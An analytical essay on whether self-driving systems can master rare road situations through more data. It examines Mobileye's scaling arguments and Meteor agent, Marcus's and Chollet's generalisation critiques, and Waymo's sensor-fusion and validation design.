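| b | Exponent, memorising learner | Data needed to halve | Exponent, Mobileye's model | Data needed to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
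| 2 | 0.50 | 4 times | 0.25 | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 8 times | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 32 times | 0.10 | 1,024 times |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2,048 times | 0.05 | 4.2 million times |

### How far the argument reaches

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the obstacle as "fundamental information-theoretic limits", which is too strong. The derivation shows a limit on the speed of one training method. The model class contains a correct solution, and the information is sufficient because each rare example has one fixed answer, which Hutter's memorising learner would know after seeing the example once.

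Even for that method, the noise matters only when p is smaller than 1/d. If d is a million and the example occurs once in a million scenes, the formula requires only about one appearance. A camera image has millions of inputs, but neighbouring pixels change together, so ordinary scenes vary in far fewer independent directions. The essay doesn't estimate the right d for driving, and without an estimate nobody can say how rare a situation has to be before the noise matters.

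A more technical weakness is that the essay's noise estimate applies only until training separates the rare examples from the common ones, and the essay does not work out how long that takes. In the solution the appendix describes, the hidden neurons that handle rare examples switch off whenever a common example comes in, and a neuron that is off isn't updated. Once the two groups are separated, the common examples therefore stop disturbing the rare ones. The essay's suggestion that deeper networks would do even worse is a conjecture.

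Most large networks also don't learn by plain stochastic gradient descent. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) compared plain gradient descent with Adam, a popular method that adjusts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients. In one experiment, they added about 10,000 new classes with five images each to a standard set of handwritten digits, which had about 5,000 images of each digit. These rare classes made up half of the data. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam made progress on both halves.

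This is encouraging for learning rare cases from ordinary data, but it doesn't refute Mobileye's argument. Each step in this experiment used the whole dataset, so there was no random variation between batches. Gradient descent was slow because a rare class contributes little to the average push, and Adam enlarges small pushes. When training uses random batches, Adam also enlarges the noise on the same parameter, so the ratio of signal to noise may not improve. Kunstner and colleagues also focused on training loss, which doesn't show how well the network would handle new examples. However, they found that giving rare classes more weight can speed up plain gradient descent, which supports Mobileye's broader point about the composition of the training data.

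### The exponents taken from language models

In their essays, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support the theory with a calculation based on the "Chinchilla law", which describes how language models improve. They say that under this law, error falls as data increases, with an exponent below 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, reducing the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ takes 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as much data. They calculate that reducing it from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ takes 10⁴⁰ times as much, which they call "a wall".

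The sums are right, but the exponent is not Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the language model of that name, fitted this formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of text the model learns from. The irreducible term, 1.69, reflects how unpredictable text is. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, are even further from 0.1.

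The essays' figure resembles the older exponents that Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which were 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. They fitted the whole loss without separating out an irreducible term, which makes the improvement look slower. The table shows how much the choice of exponent matters.

| Exponent for data | Data needed for a hundredfold reduction | Data needed for a ten-thousandfold reduction |
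|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Mobileye's essays) | 10²⁰ times | 10⁴⁰ times |
| 0.28 (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 14 million times | 190 trillion times |
| 0.37 (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 290,000 times | 86 billion times |

The last two rows apply only to the part of the loss that depends on data.

Mobileye's figure is therefore too high by a factor of between seven trillion and several hundred trillion. Its practical conclusion still partly holds, since no company can collect 290,000 times as much driving as it has now. But these exponents come from models that predict text, and the exponents for driving may be quite different. Extrapolating this far is also risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula closely matches the runs used to fit it but predicts larger runs badly, and that the errors grow as it extrapolates further.

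Slow improvement in language models would also be weak evidence for the signal-to-noise mechanism, because other mechanisms produce similar curves. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponents from how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance and how much a longer context helps in guessing the next token. Their predictions closely match the exponents they measured on two collections of text. In an earlier analysis by Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), a heavy tail sets the exponent for classification but not for next-token prediction. Novikov concludes that, in general, nobody can infer how a learner works internally from the shape of its learning curve.

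The theory fits the correct exponents better than the ones in the essays. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest b = 2 for natural language, which gives an exponent of 0.25, close to Hoffmann's 0.28. They offer no measured b for driving. They point out that b = 1.25 gives an exponent of exactly 0.1, "the empirical ballpark", but they wrongly attribute that ballpark to Chinchilla.

### What a better mix can gain

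In Mobileye's formula, the required number of steps is inversely proportional to the square of p, the situation's share of the training examples. A developer can change that share, and raising it from one in a million to one in ten thousand reduces the number of steps by a factor of 10,000. Even for the memorising learner, the reduction would be a factor of 100. The case for changing the mix therefore does not depend on an exponent of 0.1.

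Novikov works out the best mix for a learner that needs to see each situation once. In one example, four situations make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of what the learner will face in use. After 20 training examples in those same proportions, it fails 2.4% of the time on average. After 20 examples spread evenly over the four situations, it fails 0.3% of the time, about an eighth as often.

But with very little data, the natural mix does better instead. After two examples, it leaves 42.5% failures, compared with 56.2% for the even mix. At that point it is best to leave out the two rarest situations, which contradicts the common advice to include at least a few examples of everything. Novikov also cites image-recognition experiments in which the best weighting lay between the natural mix and a fully balanced one, and moved towards balance as the data grew.

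Novikov's result minimizes average failures, but a company worried about safety would multiply each situation's frequency by the harm a failure would do. This could bring a rare but deadly situation back into the training data. A harder problem is that the calculation requires a complete list of situations with known frequencies, which nobody has for driving.

### Scenario boosting and the Meteor agent

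Mobileye's remedy separates finding failures from fixing them. It builds on boosting, an older method that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. To keep wrongly labelled clips from dominating, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua look for the worst scenario rather than the worst example, where a scenario is a type of scene that someone can describe in words, such as a motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic. The objective of scenario boosting is

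minimize over θ: the maximum over scenarios s of (the average loss over variations of s)

where θ stands for the network's parameters. Suppose that one clip in a thousand pictures of parked lorries has a wrong label, and that the network also misses 60 of 100 fallen motorcyclists. A search for the worst single example might pick the mislabelled lorry. Averaged over its scenario, the lorry error almost vanishes, while the motorcyclists have a failure rate of 60%. Training then concentrates on the motorcyclists.

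Meteor, an AI agent, searches for these scenarios in Mobileye's collection of clips, which covers millions of hours of driving. Mobileye first had a vision-language model describe each clip in about 120 words and score it for qualities such as visibility, rarity and complexity. Meteor can search the clips by text, visual similarity or score.

The agent starts from the current network's failures on the training data and proposes a cause. In one example, it suggests that the network relies on seeing a head, torso and legs, and so gives too little weight to a person whose legs are hidden. Meteor turns this explanation into searches such as "Feet hidden by car hood" and "Draped clothing person", collects the most informative results, and runs the network on them. If the loss is much higher than average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the examples on for training. If not, it attributes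 the original failure to chance.

This test is the most convincing part of the method because the agent's explanation has to predict failures on clips the agent did not start from. The test needs correct labels for those clips, and it is easier to label whether a pedestrian is present than to label a driving decision with several good answers. The essays therefore recommend giving a network extra tasks, such as tracking objects, to make the training signal less ambiguous.

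The maximum in the scenario boosting formula doesn't account for how often a scenario occurs. A scene that the fleet will meet once in a trillion miles can therefore take priority over one that it meets every week, as long as the network does worse on the rare one. By contrast, Novikov's calculation drops the rarest situations when data is scarce. A company with limited time would probably want a compromise that includes both frequency and harm in the objective.

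Tesla also selects clips, so it disagrees with Mobileye less than the essays' criticism of pure scaling suggests. Meteor goes beyond flagging unusual clips and tries to explain each failure and find others like it.

### Generated scenes

Some scenarios are so rare that even a huge collection holds only a few examples. Repeating those few clips thousands of times would raise their share of the training data, but the network might memorise them. Mobileye therefore built Genario, a simulator that generates realistic video of the scenarios that Meteor has found. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), Genario can move an obstacle, change its shape or size, and show the same scene at night or in rain, snow, glare or fog.

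Waymo announced its own generator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It adapts Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive scenes, to produce camera images and matching lidar readings. Engineers can request events that the fleet has almost no chance of recording, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

Generated variations like these address the shortage of examples, but they help only to the extent that they get the important details right. A video of a fallen motorcyclist may look perfect but still show the wrong movements when the rider tries to get up. A thousand versions of one accident in different weather also add much less than a thousand different accidents would, because the rider's position and the reactions of other drivers may stay the same.

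Mobileye's May 2026 articles include many example scenarios but no error rates from before and after training on them. They show that the tools can find and generate interesting scenes, but not that the cars drive more safely as a result. Better evidence comes from experiments that compare training on targeted data with training on the same amount of randomly chosen data.

### Scenarios that nobody has thought of

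Koopman made the most obvious objection in 2018, when he noted that simulation "only tests things you have thought of" and defined edge cases as the things nobody thought of. A larger generator doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still has to tell it what to generate.

Meteor partly answers the objection. Its search started from an actual failure, so nobody had to imagine the pedestrian with hidden legs in advance. A named scenario can also cover many scenes that no one has recorded. If "person with hidden legs" covers a thousand variations and the network learns them all from a few hundred, this kind of fix turns Koopman's hopeless case into the hopeful one.

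But the search can start only from failures already in the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as "simply a scenario the VLRM agent can name" (VLRM is the vision-language-reasoning model behind Meteor). By that definition, a weakness the agent can't name isn't a reproducible error, even if the car fails in the same way every time. The maximum in their formula covers only the scenarios on the agent's list, so a low value doesn't bound the failures in other scenarios.

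Mobileye accepts part of this. It says Meteor is not meant to target "black swan" events, which it describes as essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. That is reasonable for a training tool, as there is little to learn from an event if nothing similar will happen again. But it leaves a safety risk, because many different one-off events can together cause a lot of crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua believe the tail is "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools", but Koopman disagrees. He expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations of ordinary things, but bets it won't be enough.

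## The case that learned models fail outside what they were trained on

Koopman would win that bet if driving networks can handle only scenes that resemble their training examples. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks have this limit. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he distinguishes interpolation, predicting cases that lie between known examples, from extrapolation, predicting cases beyond them. Koopman's car, trained on dry days and wet days, would have to interpolate on a damp road and extrapolate on a frozen one. Marcus holds that networks are good at interpolating but unreliable at extrapolating, while people can do both.

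Marcus applied this to cars in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, an essay from August 2023. California had just allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to operate around the clock across San Francisco, and within days a driverless car got stuck in concrete. "No matter how much data these things are trained on, there's always something new," he wrote. A person who knows little about parades can still work out that it is best to stop and wait, but a car may be confused by the crowd because it doesn't match what the car has learned about individual people. On this view, more data lets a car handle more situations, but it will keep meeting new ones that its training didn't cover.

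### Copying binary numbers

Marcus's classic example is small enough to work through completely. He published the argument in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998) and explained it more fully in *Relations between Variables* (2003). A network has four inputs and four outputs, one for each digit of a binary number, and its task is to copy the number. It trains on these examples:

| Input | Correct output |
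|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

Marcus trained a network to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which end in 0. When given 1111, it generally answered 1110, while people answer 1111. Adding more hidden units or layers didn't help.

The cause is easiest to see in a network with no hidden layer, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Write w_jk for the weight from input k to output j. After each example, training changes that weight in proportion to

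(correct output j − actual output j) × input k

The last input is 0 in every example, so this product is always 0 and the weights leading from that input never change. The last output should also be 0 every time, so training only teaches it to stay at 0. What the network learns about copying the other three digits doesn't enter either calculation. With a hidden layer, the outputs share some weights, but each output still has its own final weights, which training adjusts separately.

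As Marcus says, the network has made no mathematical mistake. The examples fit both "copy the number" and "round down to the nearest even number", and a million more even numbers would also fit both rules. The error is therefore an architectural limit. It lies in how the learner generalises rather than in the functions the network can represent, because the same network would copy every number correctly if somebody set its weights by hand.

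### Repairing one digit or all of them

Adding odd numbers to the training examples fixes only the last digit. Suppose the numbers have five binary digits and the network trains on even numbers below 16, so the first and last digits are always 0. The table shows how a network with no hidden layer would then copy 31 (11111).

| Weights | Training numbers | Output for 11111 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each digit | Even numbers below 16 | 01110 |
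| Separate for each digit | All numbers below 16 | 01111 |
| Separate for each digit | All numbers below 31 | 11111 |
| One weight shared by all digits | Even numbers below 16 | 11111 |

The network in the bottom row learns only one number, the factor by which it multiplies every digit. It learns from the middle digits that this factor is 1, and it then copies the first and last digits correctly even though no training example had a 1 in either position. An architectural fix like this changes how broadly the system applies what it learns from each example, so the system needs no new examples.

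Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test in *Extrapolation in NLP*, training networks on the even numbers from 0 to 31 and testing them on the odd ones. A plain network had a mean squared error of 0.000008 on the even numbers and 0.99 on the odd ones. A convolutional network, which slides one set of weights across all the digits, had an error of 0.00003 on the odd numbers. They also fixed the plain network by swapping the codes for 0 and 1, which changed only the form of the input. They call this "a cheap hack" because it would not work if more than one digit stayed constant in training.

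An architectural fix works only if the designer picks the right regularity. The network with one shared weight could never learn to round down to an even number, however many examples it received. If rounding had been the real task, weight sharing would have caused the failure, and the limit this time would have been in the model class.

More data can replace a new design when the missing cases are few and someone can list them. Mitchell and colleagues also tested networks that judge whether one English sentence contradicts another. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, but a standard network's accuracy on contradictory pairs fell from 85.9% to 78.1% when they swapped the order of the sentences. A version with the symmetry built in scored 85.7% before the swap and 85.2% after it. Training the standard network on each pair in both orders would probably have prevented much of the drop too,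 but would have doubled the data. Marcus himself grants that with infinite data and computing power "there might be little need for any other technique".

Driving networks already benefit from some fixes of this kind. Convolution helps a camera network that learned to recognise cyclists on the left of the image recognise them on the right, and Marcus accepts that it solves this particular problem. But nobody knows which regularity to build in for a pedestrian leaning on a stop sign. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021), a reply to Marcus, points out that a network that reads handwritten digits takes in pixels and puts out categories, so there is no obvious "copy" rule for it to find. The same is true of a network that turns camera images into a path. The copying example therefore shows that a network can have a blind spot that no amount of similar data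 will remove, but not how many such blind spots a driving network has.

Marcus suggests an architecture that manipulates symbols, which means it applies a rule to a variable whatever the variable's value. A modular system's planner does something like this when it keeps clear of any box in its lane, including a box around an object never seen on a road before. But a perception network has to produce the box first, and that network learned from examples.

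### Dense sampling

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, put the argument in more general terms in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines local generalisation as handling new cases from a known distribution, after training on examples that cover it densely. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of tasks, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. He gives a Level 5 car, which can drive itself anywhere a person could, as one example of a system that would need broad generalisation.

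Chollet compared deep learning to a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by using the action stored for the most similar one. Adding situations makes the table drive better, but it doesn't widen the range of new situations each entry can handle. He thought the networks of 2019 could reach any level of skill this way, but only with "a dense sampling of the input-cross-target space", which means examples close to every combination of situation and correct response. He called this impractical for Level 5 driving, and cited a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough to teach a network to drive by plain imitation.

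Dense coverage takes so much data because each added feature multiplies the number of possible scenes. Suppose twelve features describe a scene, such as the weather, the light and the type of road user ahead, and each has five possible values. There are then 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations, and a thirteenth feature raises the number to 1.2 billion. A learner that could study each feature separately and combine what it had learned would need to learn only 60 values. Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes, and how close they come to the second matters more than the size of the fleet. The larger numbers also exaggerate the problem, because many combinations call for the same action, as when a car passes a parked lorry that could be red or blue but needs the same space either way.

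Chollet was writing about how to measure intelligence, and he concedes that adding data is "a fair strategy" for someone who only wants skill at one task, as a robotaxi company does. His objection to the company's plan is therefore practical and rests on the heavy tail, since driving involves too many situations to sample densely.

He warns with the example of OpenAI's program Five, which had 45,000 years of practice at the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its release to the public, weaker players found ways to beat it reliably, so even that much experience can leave gaps. Tesla's fleet drives for 45,000 years every three months, by the company's figure of 500 years a day. But the players were searching for Five's weaknesses, and most road users have no reason to search for a car's.

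Chollet allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise more strongly. He argued that high skill alone could not demonstrate this, because developers can raise a system's skill by training it on more data. A proper test would use situations new to both the system and its developers.

### The teenager's twenty hours

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks and spent years leading AI research at Meta, compares how quickly people and machines learn to drive. On a lecture slide, LeCun (2024) wrote that a 17-year-old needs only 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, and that unlimited Level 5 driving still didn't exist. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the best driving systems of the time needed millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of trials in simulation, and they still drove less reliably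 than people. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews, LeCun says that a car using the reinforcement learning of the day would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times to learn not to.

A lack of data can hardly explain the difference, even though the teenager has been learning about the world since birth. At 16 waking hours a day, 17 years come to about 100,000 hours, while Tesla's fleet drives 4.4 million hours every day. That is a large gap even if the company keeps only a small part of its recordings. The content of the hours may explain more. A child slips on ice, chases balls and watches other people change their minds, and driving recordings capture little of this first-hand experience.

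The comparison also overstates how quickly people learn to drive well. A person with twenty hours of practice is still a beginner, and beginners crash much more often than experienced drivers. A robotaxi company wants a car that is safer than both. Slow learning is also not a limit of the design, since a large enough fleet might still supply the experience.

LeCun thinks teenagers learn to drive so quickly because people have a world model, an internal model of how things behave. Someone who has never driven on snow still knows that it is slippery and that the car may skid. He therefore proposes a different architecture, in which one module predicts the outcome of each possible sequence of actions, another scores how bad each outcome would be, and a third searches for the sequence with the best score. The car carries out the first step and then plans again. A network that only imitates drivers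 has no example to copy on its first snowy road, whereas a car with LeCun's design could predict the skid and slow down, provided that its world model had learned about snow from some other source.

That condition matters because the world model is also a learned network and could be wrong about things it has never observed. But it can learn largely from observation, and video of snow, for example, is plentiful and doesn't have to show any driving. LeCun's design would reduce the need for recordings of rare situations, but it would still depend on data.

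LeCun has been less absolute about cars than his slide suggests. In the interview *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he called companies such as Wayve "a little too optimistic" for thinking a large network could learn almost anything from enough data. But he thought it "entirely possible" that Level 5 cars would arrive without common sense.

### Knowledge from outside the driving logs

In an interview with Ross in *Q&A* from about 2020, Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, gave a good example of what common sense adds. A mother holding a child's hand at a red light will almost certainly wait, while two teenagers with skateboards may well cross. A driver knows this without having watched 100,000 teenagers. Pratt said a network could learn the pattern from suitable recordings, but "you'd have to know to do it".

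Vision-language models, like the one Waymo uses for odd scenes, weaken that objection. Their training material can include teenagers, parades and mattresses falling off car roofs, so the driving company doesn't have to think of these cases in advance. Developers can train such a model further on driving until it also outputs a path, and many call the result a vision-language-action model. It can write out its reasoning before it chooses the path. For example, it might write that a single rope is holding a mattress to the car ahead and that the mattress could fall, then choose a path that leaves a longer gap.

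*Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) describes a dataset for training such models that Motional, a robotaxi developer, released in June 2026. Motional and a laboratory at UCLA selected 20,000 clips, totaling 105 hours, from 10,000 hours of human driving in Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Singapore. The clips show things like wrong-way drivers, animals, road debris and people stepping out from behind obstacles. They come with 247,000 annotations, about twelve per clip, which describe where things are, which action is right and why, or the risks of a different action.

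Suppose a clip shows a ladder lying in the lane. An ordinary recording contains only the path the driver took around it. The annotations would add that the ladder is too thick to drive over, and that braking hard would have been dangerous with a lorry close behind. Those reasons also apply to a log or a wardrobe, so a model that learns them could get more from one clip than a model that learns only the path.

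Kannan writes that a driving model has to "think through a situation it has never encountered before". That is the right goal, but the announcement reports no driving results for a model trained on the clips, so it gives no evidence that training on them achieves it. The dataset also has a category for unknown objects, but they are no longer unknown to a model that has trained on them. A better test would leave whole kinds of scene out of training, for instance by training only on clips without animals and then testing on clips with them. Even this would be easier than Chollet's test, because the model's general training would have included animals, and its developers would know that the test did too. Chollet's test would require the developers to finish the model first and then test it on kinds of scene they had not anticipated.

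### New design or another kind of data

If a model pretrained on images and text does better on unseen situations, both sides can cite the result as support. Pretraining changes only the starting values of the network's parameters, not its design, so it amounts to adding data of a different kind. It might fix some failures that no number of driving recordings would. Marcus would then be right about networks that learn only from driving logs, but the remedy would still be more data, as the defenders of data argue.

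The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich suggested why such a cure might work. In a Twitter reply to Marcus, reported by Mitchell and colleagues, he argued that no method truly extrapolates, and that apparent extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the new case and the old one look alike. A mattress in the road has little in common with a cardboard box as raw pixels, but the two are close together in a representation that includes "large, soft, not fixed down".

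*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) supports this with a task much like copying, in which a network classifies two symbols as the same or different. The network could not generalise to symbols missing from its training when each symbol had its own input, but it partly could when the symbols shared features. Mitchell and colleagues chose a helpful encoding by hand when they swapped the codes for 0 and 1. Pretraining may produce helpful encodings automatically, and for far more things than a designer could list.

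In another experiment, Marcus trained a network on two tasks, copying a binary number and inverting it (turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1). A separate input specified the task. The network practised inverting all 16 four-digit numbers, half of which end in 1, but it practised copying only those that end in 0. It failed to copy 1111, so what it had learned about the last digit from inverting did not carry over to copying.

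A driving model could fail in the same way. It might describe the loose mattress perfectly and explain the danger, while the part that produces the path has never learned to leave more room. Marcus's network was tiny and had almost no shared representation, so a modern model may well not fail this way. But because it could, good answers to questions about a scene are weak evidence of good driving in it.

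Writing out the reasoning is closer to a design change, because the model can use its own words as an intermediate step, but it learns to do this from annotations, which are also data. To separate the effects of pretraining and written reasoning, researchers could train four versions of a model on the same driving clips, covering every combination of the two. Closed-loop tests on kinds of scene withheld from training would then show which change prevents which failures, which would be more useful to an engineer than classifying the improvement as architecture or data.

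### What the argument predicted

Marcus's theory predicts exactly which digit the copying network will get wrong, but for cars it predicts only that they will sometimes fail in situations unlike their training. It gives no failure rate, and no way to measure before a failure how unlike the training a situation is. "There's always something new" is equally true of a car that fails every thousand miles and one that fails every hundred million, but only the first is unfit for the road. Novelty also doesn't explain every well-known failure, since Waymo's cars passed school buses that they had already recognised and yielded to.

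Driverless cars' record since 2023 has contradicted the tone of Marcus's essay from that year more than its literal claims. He wrote that there were no "truly self-driving cars yet", because every one had either a safety driver or a remote observer who could help. He called it "insane" to expand to driving everywhere, all the time, without a solution to edge cases. By August 2026, Waymo was running driverless cars in 15 US cities, though they kept meeting situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Waymo still uses remote assistants, so its cars would not meet his definition. But a service can evidently grow a long way without a general solution to edge cases, which a reader of the essay would not have expected.

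Chollet and LeCun wrote about Level 5, so a robotaxi service that stays within chosen cities does not contradict them. Pratt came closest to describing what happened. He expected driverless cars to come to cities first, with limits on where and how fast they could drive, and he stressed that nothing showed full self-driving to be impossible.

LeCun still holds the general argument. He has left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI, and at a conference in July 2026 he explained why he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). If he is right, driving models built on vision-language models will share some of the weaknesses of large language models, and a system that plans with a learned world model should need far fewer examples to handle its first snowy road.

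## The case that sensors, computing power and system design set the limit

A car with a good world model would still skid if its sensors couldn't detect the ice or its computer finished the calculation too late. Waymo makes a similar argument about today's systems. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, the vice president in charge of Waymo's onboard software, says that pure end-to-end systems fall short of the company's "safety bar" when they have to drive as much as its fleet does. In August 2026, Waymo also said that cameras alone "aren't enough" and that an independent layer has to check every path the networks propose.

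Waymo also sees value in more data. It trains its networks end to end, expects them to improve with scale as language models have, and holds that nothing can replace driverless miles on real roads. It also has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour a company with more than 15 years of testing.

### How Waymo's system chooses a path

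Suppose a police officer is waving traffic around a crashed van. The sensor fusion encoder, the fast component of Waymo's system, combines the latest camera, lidar and radar readings. It matches lidar distance measurements to camera pixels of the same surfaces to locate the officer, the van and any traffic cones precisely in three dimensions. In older systems, a programmer decided what to record about each object, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Waymo's encoder learns its own description of each object, a list of numbers that might represent the position of the officer's arms. Understanding AI suspects the encoder resembles MoST, a Waymo research system from 2024.

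A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, processes the camera images as a whole and interprets the officer's gestures. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at locating objects, so it uses this one only for hints about what the scene means.

The world decoder uses the results of both components to predict what other road users will do, map the surrounding road and generate a path for the car. The car also carries a detailed map from earlier drives, which Waymo treats as one more input. Such a map can show where a lane line is when rain or snow covers it.

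Along with the learned descriptions, the system produces structured outputs that a person or another program can read, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. The last step, the validation layer, uses these outputs to check paths and can block any that fail. For example, a program can calculate whether a path passes too close to the officer from the officer's position, but not from a steering angle alone.

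The layer is partly learned, and its value depends on how independent it is of the networks it checks. Suppose the networks propose a dangerous path once in a million miles, and the layer misses 1% of dangerous paths. If it misses them at random, one gets through every 100 million miles. But if a fifth of the dangerous paths arise because the encoder overlooked an object, and the layer relies on the encoder's list of objects, it will pass all of those and still miss 1% of the rest. A dangerous path will then get through about every 4.8 million miles. In Waymo's December 2025 description, the decoder supplies some of the signals for validation, which suggests that the decoder and the layer share at least some information.

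### The objection to pure end-to-end systems

Waymo tried a simpler design in EMMA, a research model it published in 2024. EMMA was built on Gemini and produced a driving path directly from camera images, along with the objects and road layout in the scene. According to Understanding AI, it handled complicated scenes much better than a traditional modular system, but it was weak at spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov says such a design is very easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

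EMMA's poor sense of space may have come from relying on cameras, and its heavy computing needs from the size of its language model. Neither weakness follows from end-to-end training, and a smaller network with lidar might avoid both. Waymo gives no failure rates for the two designs, so outsiders can't tell how far short the end-to-end design fell or whether it was still improving.

Dolgov's point about testing applies more directly to systems without interfaces. Waymo's engineers can take a scene with known objects and check whether the encoder found them all. If a network outputs only steering and acceleration, engineers can't tell from a correct turn whether it detected the pedestrian or just followed the car ahead. Tesla's optional debugging outputs help, but the network could label a pedestrian correctly and still steer badly.

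The designs may also be more alike than the companies suggest. Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", which Understanding AI compares to Waymo's sensor fusion encoder. Understanding AI adds that without that encoder, Waymo's system would look much like Tesla's and Wayve's.

### When the sensor reading does not contain the answer

The claim that a car's inputs limit its performance is a claim about L*, the lowest loss that any function of those inputs can reach. Let x be everything the car receives, including the last few seconds of video, and suppose that a road with a pedestrian on it and an empty road produce the same x. A network that brakes for the pedestrian will then also brake on the empty road. More recordings can improve the estimate of how often a pedestrian is present when the car receives x, but they can't help the network tell the two roads apart.

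If a car must choose between braking and driving on, the lowest share of wrong decisions that any function can reach is

the sum over all readings x of min( P(x and "brake" is right), P(x and "drive on" is right) )

For each reading, the best function chooses whichever action is right more often, and it is wrong the rest of the time.

Suppose self-driving cars approach a crossing 100,000 times with the sun low ahead, and a pedestrian is in the road 100 of those times. In a fifth of the approaches, whether or not anyone is there, glare whites out the relevant part of every camera image. The cameras therefore give the same reading for 20 approaches with a pedestrian and 19,980 with an empty road. Suppose the cars also have a radar that detects 90% of those 20 pedestrians and gives a false alarm on 1% of those empty roads.

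| What the car does in glare | Pedestrians missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only, always drives on | 20 | 0 |
| Cameras only, always brakes | 0 | 19,980 |
| Cameras and radar, brakes when the radar reports something | 2 | about 200 |

No amount of camera data would let a car brake for all 20 pedestrians without also braking on the 19,980 empty roads. Even with radar, a car trained only to minimise the number of wrong decisions would always drive on, because that is wrong 20 times, while following the radar is wrong about 202 times. If missing a pedestrian counts as 100 times worse than a needless stop, the total penalty is 2,000 for always driving on, 19,980 for always braking and about 400 for following the radar. The benefit of a sensor therefore depends partly on how the training objective weighs different mistakes.

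An extra sensor can't raise the lowest possible loss, because a function doesn't have to use it. In 2025, Elon Musk argued that lidar and radar make cars less safe, because they can disagree with the cameras and the car's software then has to resolve the conflict. That can't be true of the best possible function, but it could be true of a particular trained network, which may not learn to tell reliably which sensor is right. More data should help with that problem.

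### Slowing down as a way out

The input limit applies only if the two situations need different actions, and slowing down is often acceptable in both. A car that reacts in half a second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 39 metres to stop from 45 miles an hour, but only about 15 metres from 25. If glare hides a pedestrian until the car is 25 metres away, only the slower car can stop in time. A camera-only car can therefore stay safe in poor visibility by slowing down, as careful drivers do in fog. In thick enough fog it would have to stop, so the sensors would still limit how useful the car is.

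This works only if the software detects how little the cameras show. A car that doesn't slow down in fog lacks information, but it also has a fault in its training or structure, and better training might correct that fault without an added sensor.

Two real scenes also rarely produce exactly the same sensor reading. Glare may leave a faint difference between a pedestrian and an empty road, which a network could learn to use if it saw enough examples. Musk said in April 2025 that Tesla's software reads the raw light counts from the camera sensor instead of a processed picture, so the cameras still work in glare that would wash out an ordinary photograph. This is sensible because processing can discard information but can't add any. A failure in glare therefore doesn't prove that the camera data lacked the information needed to avoid it.

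### The evidence on cameras, lidar and radar

Waymo's main evidence comes from its own training. Thirumalai told Axios that visibility was far better when cameras, lidar and radar worked together than when Waymo removed one or more of them. The Axios report gives no figures. The comparison also measures how well particular trained networks did, not the lowest loss that any network could reach, so more camera data might have closed some of the gap.

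The physical reasons are easier to check. Lidar measures shape and distance directly, while a camera system has to infer them. Radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Cameras can read signs and tell a red light from a green one, which radar can't do. Each sensor therefore has its own pairs of situations that it can't distinguish, and a combination fails only where all of its sensors are ambiguous at once. Waymo's commercial interest is also less of a problem here than in its argument about testing, because Waymo would save money by removing lidar if it could.

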